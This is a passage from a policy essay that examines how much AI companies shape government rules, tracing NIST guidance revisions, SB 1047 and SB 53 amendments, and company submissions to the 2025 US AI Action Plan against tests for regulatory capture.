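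The institute also relaxed its advice on red teams, groups that try to defeat a model's safeguards as an attacker would. In the first draft, it told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of them. In the second, independence was one of several factors to consider, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives, so a company could more easily justify using its own staff. The institute had also first advised developers to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed to misuse a model before concluding that attackers were unlikely to misuse it. In the second draft, it advised them only to evaluate whether such a team could succeed. Companies may have had practical reasons to want more freedom here, such as secrecy or a shortage of qualified outsiders, but no technical discovery could make their employees as independent as people who don't work for them.

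The institute also softened its wording on records. In the first draft, it described documentation as information that developers could share with the public or selected parties. In the second, it also allowed for "internal record-keeping".

The institute also limited the whole guide to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, and this change is harder to classify. The first draft had already told developers to compare a model with the alternatives when assessing its impact. This comparison makes an assessment more accurate, because a model that only repeats what is in any library has not made an attack easier. But the alternatives include other AI models, so if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising.

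SIIA got part of what it asked for. The institute added a note that the state of the science might make some objectives hard to achieve fully, and that the practices would then mainly help developers make progress towards them. Oddly, it also removed the word "aspirational" from its general definition of an objective and used "target outcome" instead. The institute still wanted developers that depended on keeping a model secret to adjust or halt development if the risk of theft became too great.

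It is unclear how much of this the companies caused. In the Federal Register (2025), the government attributed changes to the first round of comments, and the AI Alliance wrote that "NIST adopted many of our recommendations". But *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI rules, also welcomed changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) reports that the institute drew on more than 70 experts. The institute's staff might also have rethought the thresholds unprompted, because their first draft listed the problems of measuring misuse risk. The revision is good evidence that consultation can make technical guidance more accurate. Showing that the guidance is also better for the public takes a separate argument, because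 officials can correct a mistake and drop a safeguard in the same round of editing.

### When more evidence means more delay

If governments need better information, waiting for it may seem natural. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, says that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

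Casper and colleagues object to postponing rules that would produce evidence. Companies decide what to disclose about their models, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A system may work well for years before its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped engineers to discount the warnings. A government that acts only on the evidence it already has will tend to neglect harms that are hidden, hard to measure or new. It may never get proof of harm if it waits for that proof before requiring transparency.

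Casper and colleagues add that industries have previously used demands for evidence to delay action. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise is effective, but it shows only that calls for more evidence can be abused. People have also made such calls about risks that turned out to be small.

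Their complaint about disclosure is more specific. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list the ties that five of its 17 authors had to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not list them. These roles were hardly secret within the field, but a legislator's assistant could easily have missed them and might have read the article differently if it had named the companies. One article can't establish how common the practice is.

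The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in these. They disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now, and how much governments may do before it arrives. Tran and colleagues agree with Casper's group that delay is dangerous. They also think the lack of evidence cited in business comments conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, though the firms making those calls did not necessarily write the comments.

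### Whether outsiders can check

The main objection to the case for company expertise remains that the knowledge gap itself lets companies capture government, much as in Wagner's account of information capture. An official who depends on companies for the facts can't easily tell a useful correction from a self-serving one, and the more valuable the companies' help is, the more dependent the official becomes.

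Competing submissions partly address this problem. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, commented on the first draft of the misuse guide. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) commented on the second. Such groups know some subjects, such as dangerous germs, better than most AI companies. They can spot a weak inference or a missing risk, but they can't correct a false statement about a test that only the company has seen.

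Nonprofits and universities also have views to promote. Tran and colleagues found that 38 organisations made 55% of commenters' citations to their own work. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. Officials therefore can't get independent evidence just by favouring nonprofits. Much of the research is at least open to inspection, because 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers post publicly before peer review.

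Independent testing goes further because officials don't have to take a company's word for the result, and joint tests by governments and companies have already found flaws in models. Governments also contribute their own knowledge. In both drafts of its guide, the US AI Safety Institute noted that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded and that developers may lack the experts to assess such risks. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent may need the government as much as the government needs the company. This gives officials some bargaining power but doesn't guarantee them access to the model.

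A legislature can also require companies to hand over information. Meyer and colleagues describe two American laws on chemicals. A company that wants to register a pesticide must supply data on its toxicity, people's exposure to it and what happens to it in the environment. The law on other industrial chemicals has no such requirement, so the EPA has to work from the best science available. It makes sense to treat pesticides more strictly, since they are designed to affect living things and farmers spread them on food crops. But regulators still lack enough information to assess the hazards of most chemicals in commercial use, and the United States has banned or restricted fewer than ten under the industrial chemicals law since Congress amended it in 2016. Under a law like the one for pesticides, AI companies would still run many of the tests and could still choose methods that made their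 results look good. But officials would decide which questions the companies had to answer, and would not need to offer them influence over policy in return.

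## The view that agreement with companies proves little

Sceptics doubt that anyone has shown that company policy teams change what governments do, though the teams' critics and defenders both assume it. A government that wants data centres, cheap electricity and a lead over China will often do what AI companies ask, and might have done much of it unprompted. For instance, some of what companies requested for the AI Action Plan was already the president's policy. Companies also want different things, so almost any decision will please one of them.

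### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare such a diagnosis to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police have good reason to investigate the son, but not enough evidence to convict him.

In their definition, the industry must have bent regulation repeatedly and on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore establish three things:

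1. An account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning specific enough for someone else to show that it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the older research skipped the third step. Stigler held that the "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", so a rule that enriched an industry must have had that purpose. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. They also criticise a 1992 argument about American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once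 they complied, and presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but the limits might also have lasted because American law is hard to change or because the public liked them. People who accuse AI developers of seeking barriers to entry often make the same inference when a developer that already follows a safety practice does not oppose a law requiring it.

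Evidence of motive has a similar weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but it is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

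Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases of regulatory capture. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, and even there they think proof that the industry caused the policy "remains elusive". The standard is much better for preventing false accusations than for establishing innocence, so an agency can't clear itself by pointing out that nobody has met the standard in its case.

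They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or starting again. Evidence that a company influenced an AI safety law is therefore not by itself a reason to repeal it.

### What researchers found in US rulemaking

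American rulemaking is the best place to study influence on a large scale, because researchers can compare each proposal with the final rule. The findings conflict. Tran and colleagues note in their review that some early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. But Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

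A similar pattern appears later in the process, when the White House budget office reviews important rules and interest groups can lobby it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when groups lobbied, including when only business groups did. The study found no such association when only public interest groups lobbied.

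These are the critics' best findings and are hard to dismiss, but other research suggests that much of what agencies change in response to comments is minor. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Love's figures are consistent with this, since only about a third of agencies' citations to comments came with a change to the binding text, and agencies may have had other reasons even for those changes.

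Agencies change their proposals a great deal even where nobody comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split environmental rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and used language models to match comments to each one. Their sample covered 70,075 comments on 36 prominent EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. But it also revised 51.5% of the others, and most of its revisions were to obligations nobody had addressed, so the 69% figure alone overstates its responsiveness to comments.

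Comments may not explain the remaining gap of 17.5 percentage points either. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap shrank and could have been due to chance. Some rulemakings may attract both more comments and more revision. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made little difference. The agency revised 68.3% of obligations with at least one supporter and 62.3% of those with at least one opponent.

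None of this refutes Yackee and Yackee, who asked which way rules moved as well as whether they changed. But a company that objects to a clause and then sees it revised has weaker evidence of its influence than it might think. Before crediting the objection, a researcher needs to know how often such clauses change anyway. This is usually impossible for AI policy, because so much of it came from requests for information, which included no proposed text to compare with the final version.

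### Counting requests

The simplest way to assess a particular company's influence is preference attainment, in which researchers list what the company asked for and count how many of those requests appear in the decision. Judge-Lord does something similar in *Policy Influence*, hand-coding whether each coalition of groups got the outcome it sought in a sample of agency rules.

In an invented case, a company makes ten requests in a consultation, and the government's final plan contains seven of them. A researcher checks the dates and finds that five of the seven were government policy before the company sent its submission. The submission can't have caused those five, so at most two of the ten requests can count as evidence that it changed anything. A journalist who counted all seven might report a 70% success rate. Of the five requests that were not already policy, the government granted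 two, or 40%.

Even those two may not be evidence of the company's influence. If dozens of other respondents asked for one of them, officials might well have adopted it without hearing from the company. On the other hand, the company may have had more influence than the count can show. Officials might have abandoned one of the five existing policies if the company had not defended it, or they might have got the idea for it from an informal conversation with the company the year before.

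Preference attainment has other faults. It gives a change of wording the same weight as an exemption worth billions of dollars. It also depends on what companies choose to request. A company that fills its submission with requests for things the government has already promised will look powerful. If it opens with demands it expects to lose, it will look weak even if it gets exactly the compromise it wanted.

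### Comparing texts and tracing decisions

Researchers can compare texts to find a group's wording in the official document. In work on lobbyists with inside experience of government, Dwidar and Thomas (2024) use plagiarism software to match comments to final rules. A long shared passage is good evidence that officials copied from someone, though the company and the agency may both have copied from the same statute or technical standard. The method misses ideas that officials put into their own words.

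Text comparison is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Fan and Yao used a text-similarity program to sort revisions into editorial and substantive ones, then had two people check the results without seeing the program's labels. The program did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of revision. For example, when the US AI Safety Institute replaced "verify" with "evaluate" in its advice on red teams, it changed only a few words but asked much less of developers.

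Tracing follows one decision through dated documents. The researcher establishes what the official text contained before the company wrote, what the company requested, what changed afterwards, who else was pressing for the same thing and what reasons officials gave. This can separate cause from coincidence much better than a count can, but it is slow and covers one case at a time. It also depends on what people wrote down and published, so a phone call between a lobbyist and a minister leaves a gap that the researcher may not notice.

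All three methods can miss an option that officials never proposed. Susan Webb Yackee argues in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) that interest groups may lobby before a proposal exists, to shape it or to keep the subject off the agenda. Research on public comments often ignores this stage. If an official drops the idea of a licence for powerful AI models after a private conversation with a company, researchers have no granted request to count and may have no drafts to compare or documents to trace. This favours the companies because it hides what may be their most valuable successes.

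### Tracing SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good case for tracing influence because several parties published their letters. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the chair of the Assembly committee then handling the bill. The company did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators made all its proposed amendments.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan that met certain standards, and the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose plan fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. The company argued that nobody yet knew which standards worked. It wanted the state to require a published plan, punish lies about it and otherwise hold companies liable only if a catastrophe occurred.

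On 15 August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares nine of the fifteen specific changes in Anthropic's letter with that list and with Anthropic's later account.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
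|---|---|
| Make the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in judging whether it took "reasonable care" | Granted |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Granted |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Partly granted: an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| Narrow enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly granted: fines required harm or an imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
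| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10% of a model's original cost if that is more, on adapting it | Partly granted: $10 million only |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to matters involving the safety plan | Refused, apart from lighter duties for contractors |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |

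Anthropic won between a third and two-thirds of these nine requests, depending on how one counts the partial concessions. The sequence of events is more informative. Anthropic proposed specific wording about reasonable care, and it entered the bill about three weeks later. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

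That is strong evidence of influence, but Anthropic was not the only source of pressure. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Five days later the senior Democrat on the US House science committee sent him a letter of concern (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Calvin credits academics and open-source developers as well as industry, and attributes the removal of the pricing rule to start-ups and larger companies. Wiener also had a reason to credit Anthropic generously, since a bill that a leading developer could accept was easier to defend. Anthropic probably caused some of the amendments, especially the one on reasonable care, but others had several causes.

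The letter proves that Anthropic acted to change the bill, but it doesn't prove that this was capture or that the change was bad for the public. People who think penalties after a catastrophe come too late will see a shift away from the public interest, while those who think the state would have enforced the wrong standards will see a correction. Legislators also strengthened some parts of the bill, giving the existing agency the power to make binding rules for auditors. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic worried that the audits might miss the main safety problems if the state ran them badly. It judged the bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and thought its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was "not certain of this".

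### Companies on opposite sides

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and called for federal policies instead. The letter came six days after the amendments, so it cannot have caused them, although earlier conversations might have. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

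Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The veto suited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, but not Anthropic, which had the best-documented influence on the bill's text and thought the law probably worth having. A researcher who used this decision to measure whether "industry" got its way would reach opposite answers depending on which company they chose to represent it.

The companies remained split over SB 53, which Wiener took up next. Anthropic endorsed the bill, preferring its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. OpenAI instead urged Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as meeting California's requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a parallel scheme such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google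 took no comparably public position.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024: a published safety plan, honesty about it and little state control over its contents. After vetoing the first bill, Newsom set up a working group of academics and industry experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach that Wiener then adopted. Anthropic's request came first, so the company may have shaped the law, but the experts may also have reached a similar conclusion by themselves after watching the first bill fail.

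A large study of American lobbying by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, reviewed by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, found that businesses often oppose each other and that money and lobbyists had little relation to who won. This suggests that spending is a poor measure of influence. But it doesn't rule out the influence of wealthy groups, because existing policies may reflect their past victories, which they then need only defend.

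AI companies also agree on more than their public disputes suggest. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said the federal government was best placed to handle frontier AI safety, and OpenAI held the same view about the federal role. When the leading developers all want the same thing, their disagreements on other issues don't show that they lack influence over it.

### Where officials' wishes come from

People who believe in capture have a good reply, which is that industry may have shaped what the government already wanted. Sceptics exclude those positions when they look for influence. If industry did shape them, the researcher in the invented case above would have excluded the company's greatest success, the five requests that were already policy.

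Carpenter and Moss take this possibility seriously. Their book includes a chapter by the legal scholar James Kwak on "cultural capture", in which regulators deal with an industry for so long that they begin to think like the people in it and find other approaches hard to imagine. This can happen without bribes or threats, and the officials may not notice it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural capture is more useful for weakening rules than for keeping out competitors, because all firms can unite behind less regulation, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

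California's AI bills give some support to the reply. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Wiener had described SB 1047 in much the same way, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. By the time he drafted either bill, the obvious starting point was that developers should test their own models and follow their own safety plans, and companies had done a lot to make it obvious. A researcher who began with the first draft of SB 1047 would miss that earlier influence. Yet governments had asked the companies for those commitments, so governments had influenced the companies too.

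Carpenter and Moss insist that cultural capture must meet the same standard as any other kind of capture. A critic has to show that firms deliberately tried to change how officials think, for their own benefit, and that the public lost by it. Without that requirement, the claim of cultural capture is impossible to refute, because a critic can count any official who disagrees with a company as independent and any official who agrees as captured without noticing. With it, a researcher can at least investigate the claim, by looking for what the same officials believed before they had much contact with AI companies or by comparing them with officials elsewhere who had less. If the beliefs came before the contact, the companies probably didn't cause them.

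## Whether submissions changed United States policy

The 2025 AI Action Plan is the best American test of whether company submissions change policy, because both the leading developers' requests and the finished plan are public. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. But as with most requests for information, there was no earlier draft to compare with the final plan. Officials could also reuse respondents' text without attribution. They had asked respondents for this permission, and OpenAI (2025) printed it on the first page of its submission.

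The companies had other ways of reaching officials. Axios (2025) reported in March that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark would meet officials and congressional Republicans the following week, partly to argue for tougher export controls. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, also filed its own response (*FMF Response*, 2025). A company's request could have entered the plan through any of these routes.

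### Nine requests and what became of them

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government and let it test their models, in return for protection from state laws on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. The company counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, though it conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override, or preempt, state law. Google also asked for preemption, at least of laws on frontier models, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of the responses, found that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted it too.

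Anthropic (2025) focused on national security. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, test powerful models and stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China.

The table compares nine requests with the plan and with the administration's position when the companies submitted them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's text.

| Request | Result in the plan | Administration's position before the submissions |
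|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz) | Partly granted: agencies should limit some funding to states with burdensome AI rules | None on state laws |
| Protect AI training on copyrighted work as fair use (OpenAI, Google) | Nothing on copyright | None |
| Tighten chip controls, including on the H20 (Anthropic) | Partly granted: better enforcement and new controls on chipmaking parts, but no mention of the H20 | Trump had ordered a search for loopholes in January |
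| Keep the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers of countries, with more in the top tier (OpenAI) | Not granted | None announced |
| Put no export controls on open-weight models (Meta) | Granted, with federal support for open models | No formal policy, but Vice President Vance had favoured open models as a senator |
| Restrict exports of certain model weights (Anthropic) | Not granted | None announced; a Biden rule would have controlled some closed models |
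| Speed up permits for data centres and power (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic) | Granted | Already policy |
| Set a target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 (Anthropic) | Not granted | None |
| Test models for national security risks (Anthropic, and OpenAI if voluntary) | Granted, in partnership with developers | Unclear: the AI Safety Institute still existed, but its future was in doubt |

The companies got three of their nine requests in full and part of two more. Faster permitting is poor evidence of influence, because Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and Anthropic praised him for it in its submission. OpenAI wrote that it supported "the solutions already proposed by this Administration" for financing infrastructure, such as a sovereign wealth fund. A preference-attainment count would credit both companies with influence on these points, even though the president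 already held the same positions.

The companies disagreed about open models. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, while Meta argued that controls on open weights would help China. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that IBM asked the State Department to focus on "hardware, not AI model weights". The plan's export controls match IBM's request, covering chips and chipmaking equipment but not weights. But sympathetic officials were already in place. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had recently been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which also favoured open models. If the firm's views reached the White House through him, comparing submissions with the plan would not reveal it.

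### The closest matches in wording

The closest match concerns foreign models. OpenAI suggested that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute could compare American AI with adversaries' AI and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In the plan, the White House told the institute, by then called CAISI, to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and to compare their capabilities with American ones. The Commerce Department had used almost the same language when it announced the new name in June, so if officials borrowed from OpenAI, they probably did so before then.

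The White House may not have needed OpenAI's submission to raise concerns about Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model in January 2025, and American officials had worried about the security of Chinese technology for years. "Malign foreign influence" is also a stock phrase in national security. The White House plan omits the other half of the bargain OpenAI proposed, which was protection from liability for companies that cooperate with testing.

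It is also easy to credit the wrong company for the White House's proposed "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center". Anthropic asked for channels through which AI laboratories and intelligence agencies could share information about threats, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that other industries use. But Carvão and colleagues quote a submission from True Ventures, a much less prominent investment firm, that asked for a centre with the exact name the White House used. Such centres had existed in other industries for decades, so officials could also have thought of this one themselves.

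Both Anthropic and the White House wanted federal employees to use far more AI. Anthropic proposed that the government identify every case where its employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. The White House said in the plan that agencies should give access to frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit. This would be worth a lot of money to any company selling such models. Several of these companies had asked for faster government adoption, so it is hard to attribute the policy to any one of them.

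On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. As an example, it said the plan tasked the White House budget office with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. Those words come from Anthropic's submission and do not appear in the plan. The plan gives the budget office narrower jobs, such as helping to create a set of purchasing tools and convening agencies to pilot AI in public services. Anthropic also listed the plan's call for a request for information on federal regulations that hinder AI. Its submission had made a narrower request, to remove barriers to AI use inside federal agencies.

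Anthropic was entitled to welcome these proposals, but its account overstates how close the match was. Praise from companies is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that they liked the plan. For example, Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" in statements collected by The American Presidency Project.

### Export controls outside the plan

Officials made the most important decisions on export controls before the plan appeared. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January, limited chip sales according to a country's tier. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule, which let buyers in second-tier countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Google complained that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud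 companies, and promised a fuller analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The decision suited Google best of the three, but Google's fuller analysis is very unlikely to have been decisive if officials made the decision before the analysis was due. Nvidia had also publicly attacked the rule, and Trump's officials had their own reasons to discard a Biden policy.

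Whether a submission appears to have succeeded can depend on when it is compared with policy, as the case of the H20 chip shows. In April, about a month after Anthropic asked for controls on the chip, the government began to require licences for sales to China. It reversed course in July, shortly before the AI Action Plan came out, and Anthropic objected that allowing the exports would "squander an opportunity" to extend America's lead. Anthropic's request would therefore have counted as a success in May but a failure by August. Even the apparent success would not show that Anthropic caused the April decision, as nonprofits had also asked for a tough line on China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), for example, urged the White House to deny advantages to adversaries.

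### State laws and copyright

Company influence is more plausible on state preemption, because the administration had no public position on it in March. By early summer the White House was supporting a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1. In its plan, the administration took a milder position, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, while respecting "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order that used federal broadband money as leverage and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

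Companies may have persuaded the White House, but the order of events also fits other explanations. Dean Ball, a think-tank researcher who joined the White House that spring and drafted much of the plan, had co-written an article in April on how state AI rules threatened innovation. Republicans were hostile to regulation before any of these companies had a policy team. Developers also did not all want what the White House was trying to do. Anthropic preferred a single national standard but opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

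Copyright divided the companies from the public more than any other subject. Fair use permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI argued that if American companies lost it while Chinese developers could train on everything, "the race for AI is effectively over". PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that the entertainment industry criticised OpenAI and Google for asking to keep fair use. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded raised the risk of copyright infringement, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

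The White House left copyright out of the plan, but in his speech launching it, Trump said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. The companies got the president's support but no policy, and the question stayed with the courts. That was tolerable for OpenAI, which maintained that existing law already protected its training.

### Two attempts to read all the responses

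Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors or their trade body, six from industry associations, and 14 from other companies, universities and advocacy groups. They sorted what they found into six worldviews:

- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness and transparency.
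- Open AI innovators want freely available models and data.
- Safety advocates want to prevent catastrophic risks.
- Public interest advocates want to protect rights and spread the benefits.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

A respondent could hold more than one position. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the venture capital firms were mostly accelerationists, while Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and documentation. The researchers found that the industry said little in favour of safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. Anthropic had written that developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. The study also counts Intel as a safety advocate, though in a much looser sense, mainly because it proposed security features in hardware.

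The researchers then had a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, label all 10,068 responses with up to two worldviews each. It discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, only 16 came from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones or their investors. The other 9,318 counted as "civil society", which included individuals, the bank JPMorgan, PepsiCo and the technology industry's trade associations. The study's reported gap between industry and civil society is therefore closer to a gap between technology companies and everyone else.

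The labels should also be treated with some caution. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of worldviews, but two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers do not report how often the labels matched human readers' judgments. They also instructed Gemini to label anyone who stressed American leadership in global competition as a national security hawk. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, so a sensible policy team would have used that language regardless of its views.

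The close reading is more useful for this question than the labels. However, the study came out in June 2025, before the plan, so it shows what each group wanted but not which groups got it.

In July, the IAPP compared the plan with 755 responses from organisations. It found that the plan reflected widespread requests for AI training, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. None of these was very controversial, and the Biden administration had also wanted to train workers in AI. The plan omitted other common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses. Google had asked for a national approach to privacy, so companies were among those who did not get what they wanted on that issue.

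The IAPP attributed several parts of the plan mainly to the administration's own priorities, such as its campaign against "woke AI" and its emphasis on export controls. It did the same with the pressure on state laws, although OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption, and both Axios and Just Security listed preemption among the common themes in the submissions they reviewed. The accounts probably differ because a request can be rare among 755 organisations and still be nearly universal among the companies that build frontier models. Readers can't check this because the IAPP gives no counts for its themes. In any case, an average over all respondents is a poor guide to whether a few powerful ones got what they asked for.

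### How much evidence commenters supplied

Submissions might also influence officials through the evidence they contain, which Tran and colleagues measured by counting citations. They studied 40 dockets from ten agencies and included only consultations that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, so they missed consultations whose results officials dropped. Of 13,698 comments, they excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also removed mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments.

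Another Gemini model then extracted the citations. The researchers checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. If the model was about equally accurate for every group, these errors matter less for comparing groups than for counting any one comment's sources.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression that separates the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the comment. It also allows for differences between organisations and between dockets. In simplified form, their result is:

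expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

A business comment of typical length has about 4.0 citations. For comments of the same length, universities have 2.40 times as many, or 9.6, and civil society groups have 2.32 times as many, or 9.3. Trade associations have 6.7 and individuals 2.5. These estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for universities could plausibly be from 7 to 13. Universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations all cited more than businesses did, but did not differ reliably from each other.

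Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice the typical length would have about as many expected citations as a university comment of typical length.

About half of business comments cited the business's own work at least once, and no group differed reliably from any other after Tran and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study of food companies had found. Preprints were about equally common across groups. Of the 921 different preprints that commenters cited, 401 later passed peer review.

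Businesses did stand out in one exploratory result: 64% of their citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. But this result is based on only 117 citations by businesses. The researchers also write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures show that 16% of the research businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

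Most of the 709 business comments did not come from frontier developers, but OpenAI's Action Plan submission fits the pattern. It cites nine works in 15 pages, four of them from OpenAI or its chief executive. Google's submission cites more, including a law article on mistaken patents.

The study also measures only the evidence supplied to officials, not what officials did with it, as its researchers acknowledge. A well-sourced university comment may change nothing, while an official who needs access to an unreleased model may pay close attention to a company that cites no sources. The researchers' doubts about information capture therefore don't rule out influence through access or political sympathy.

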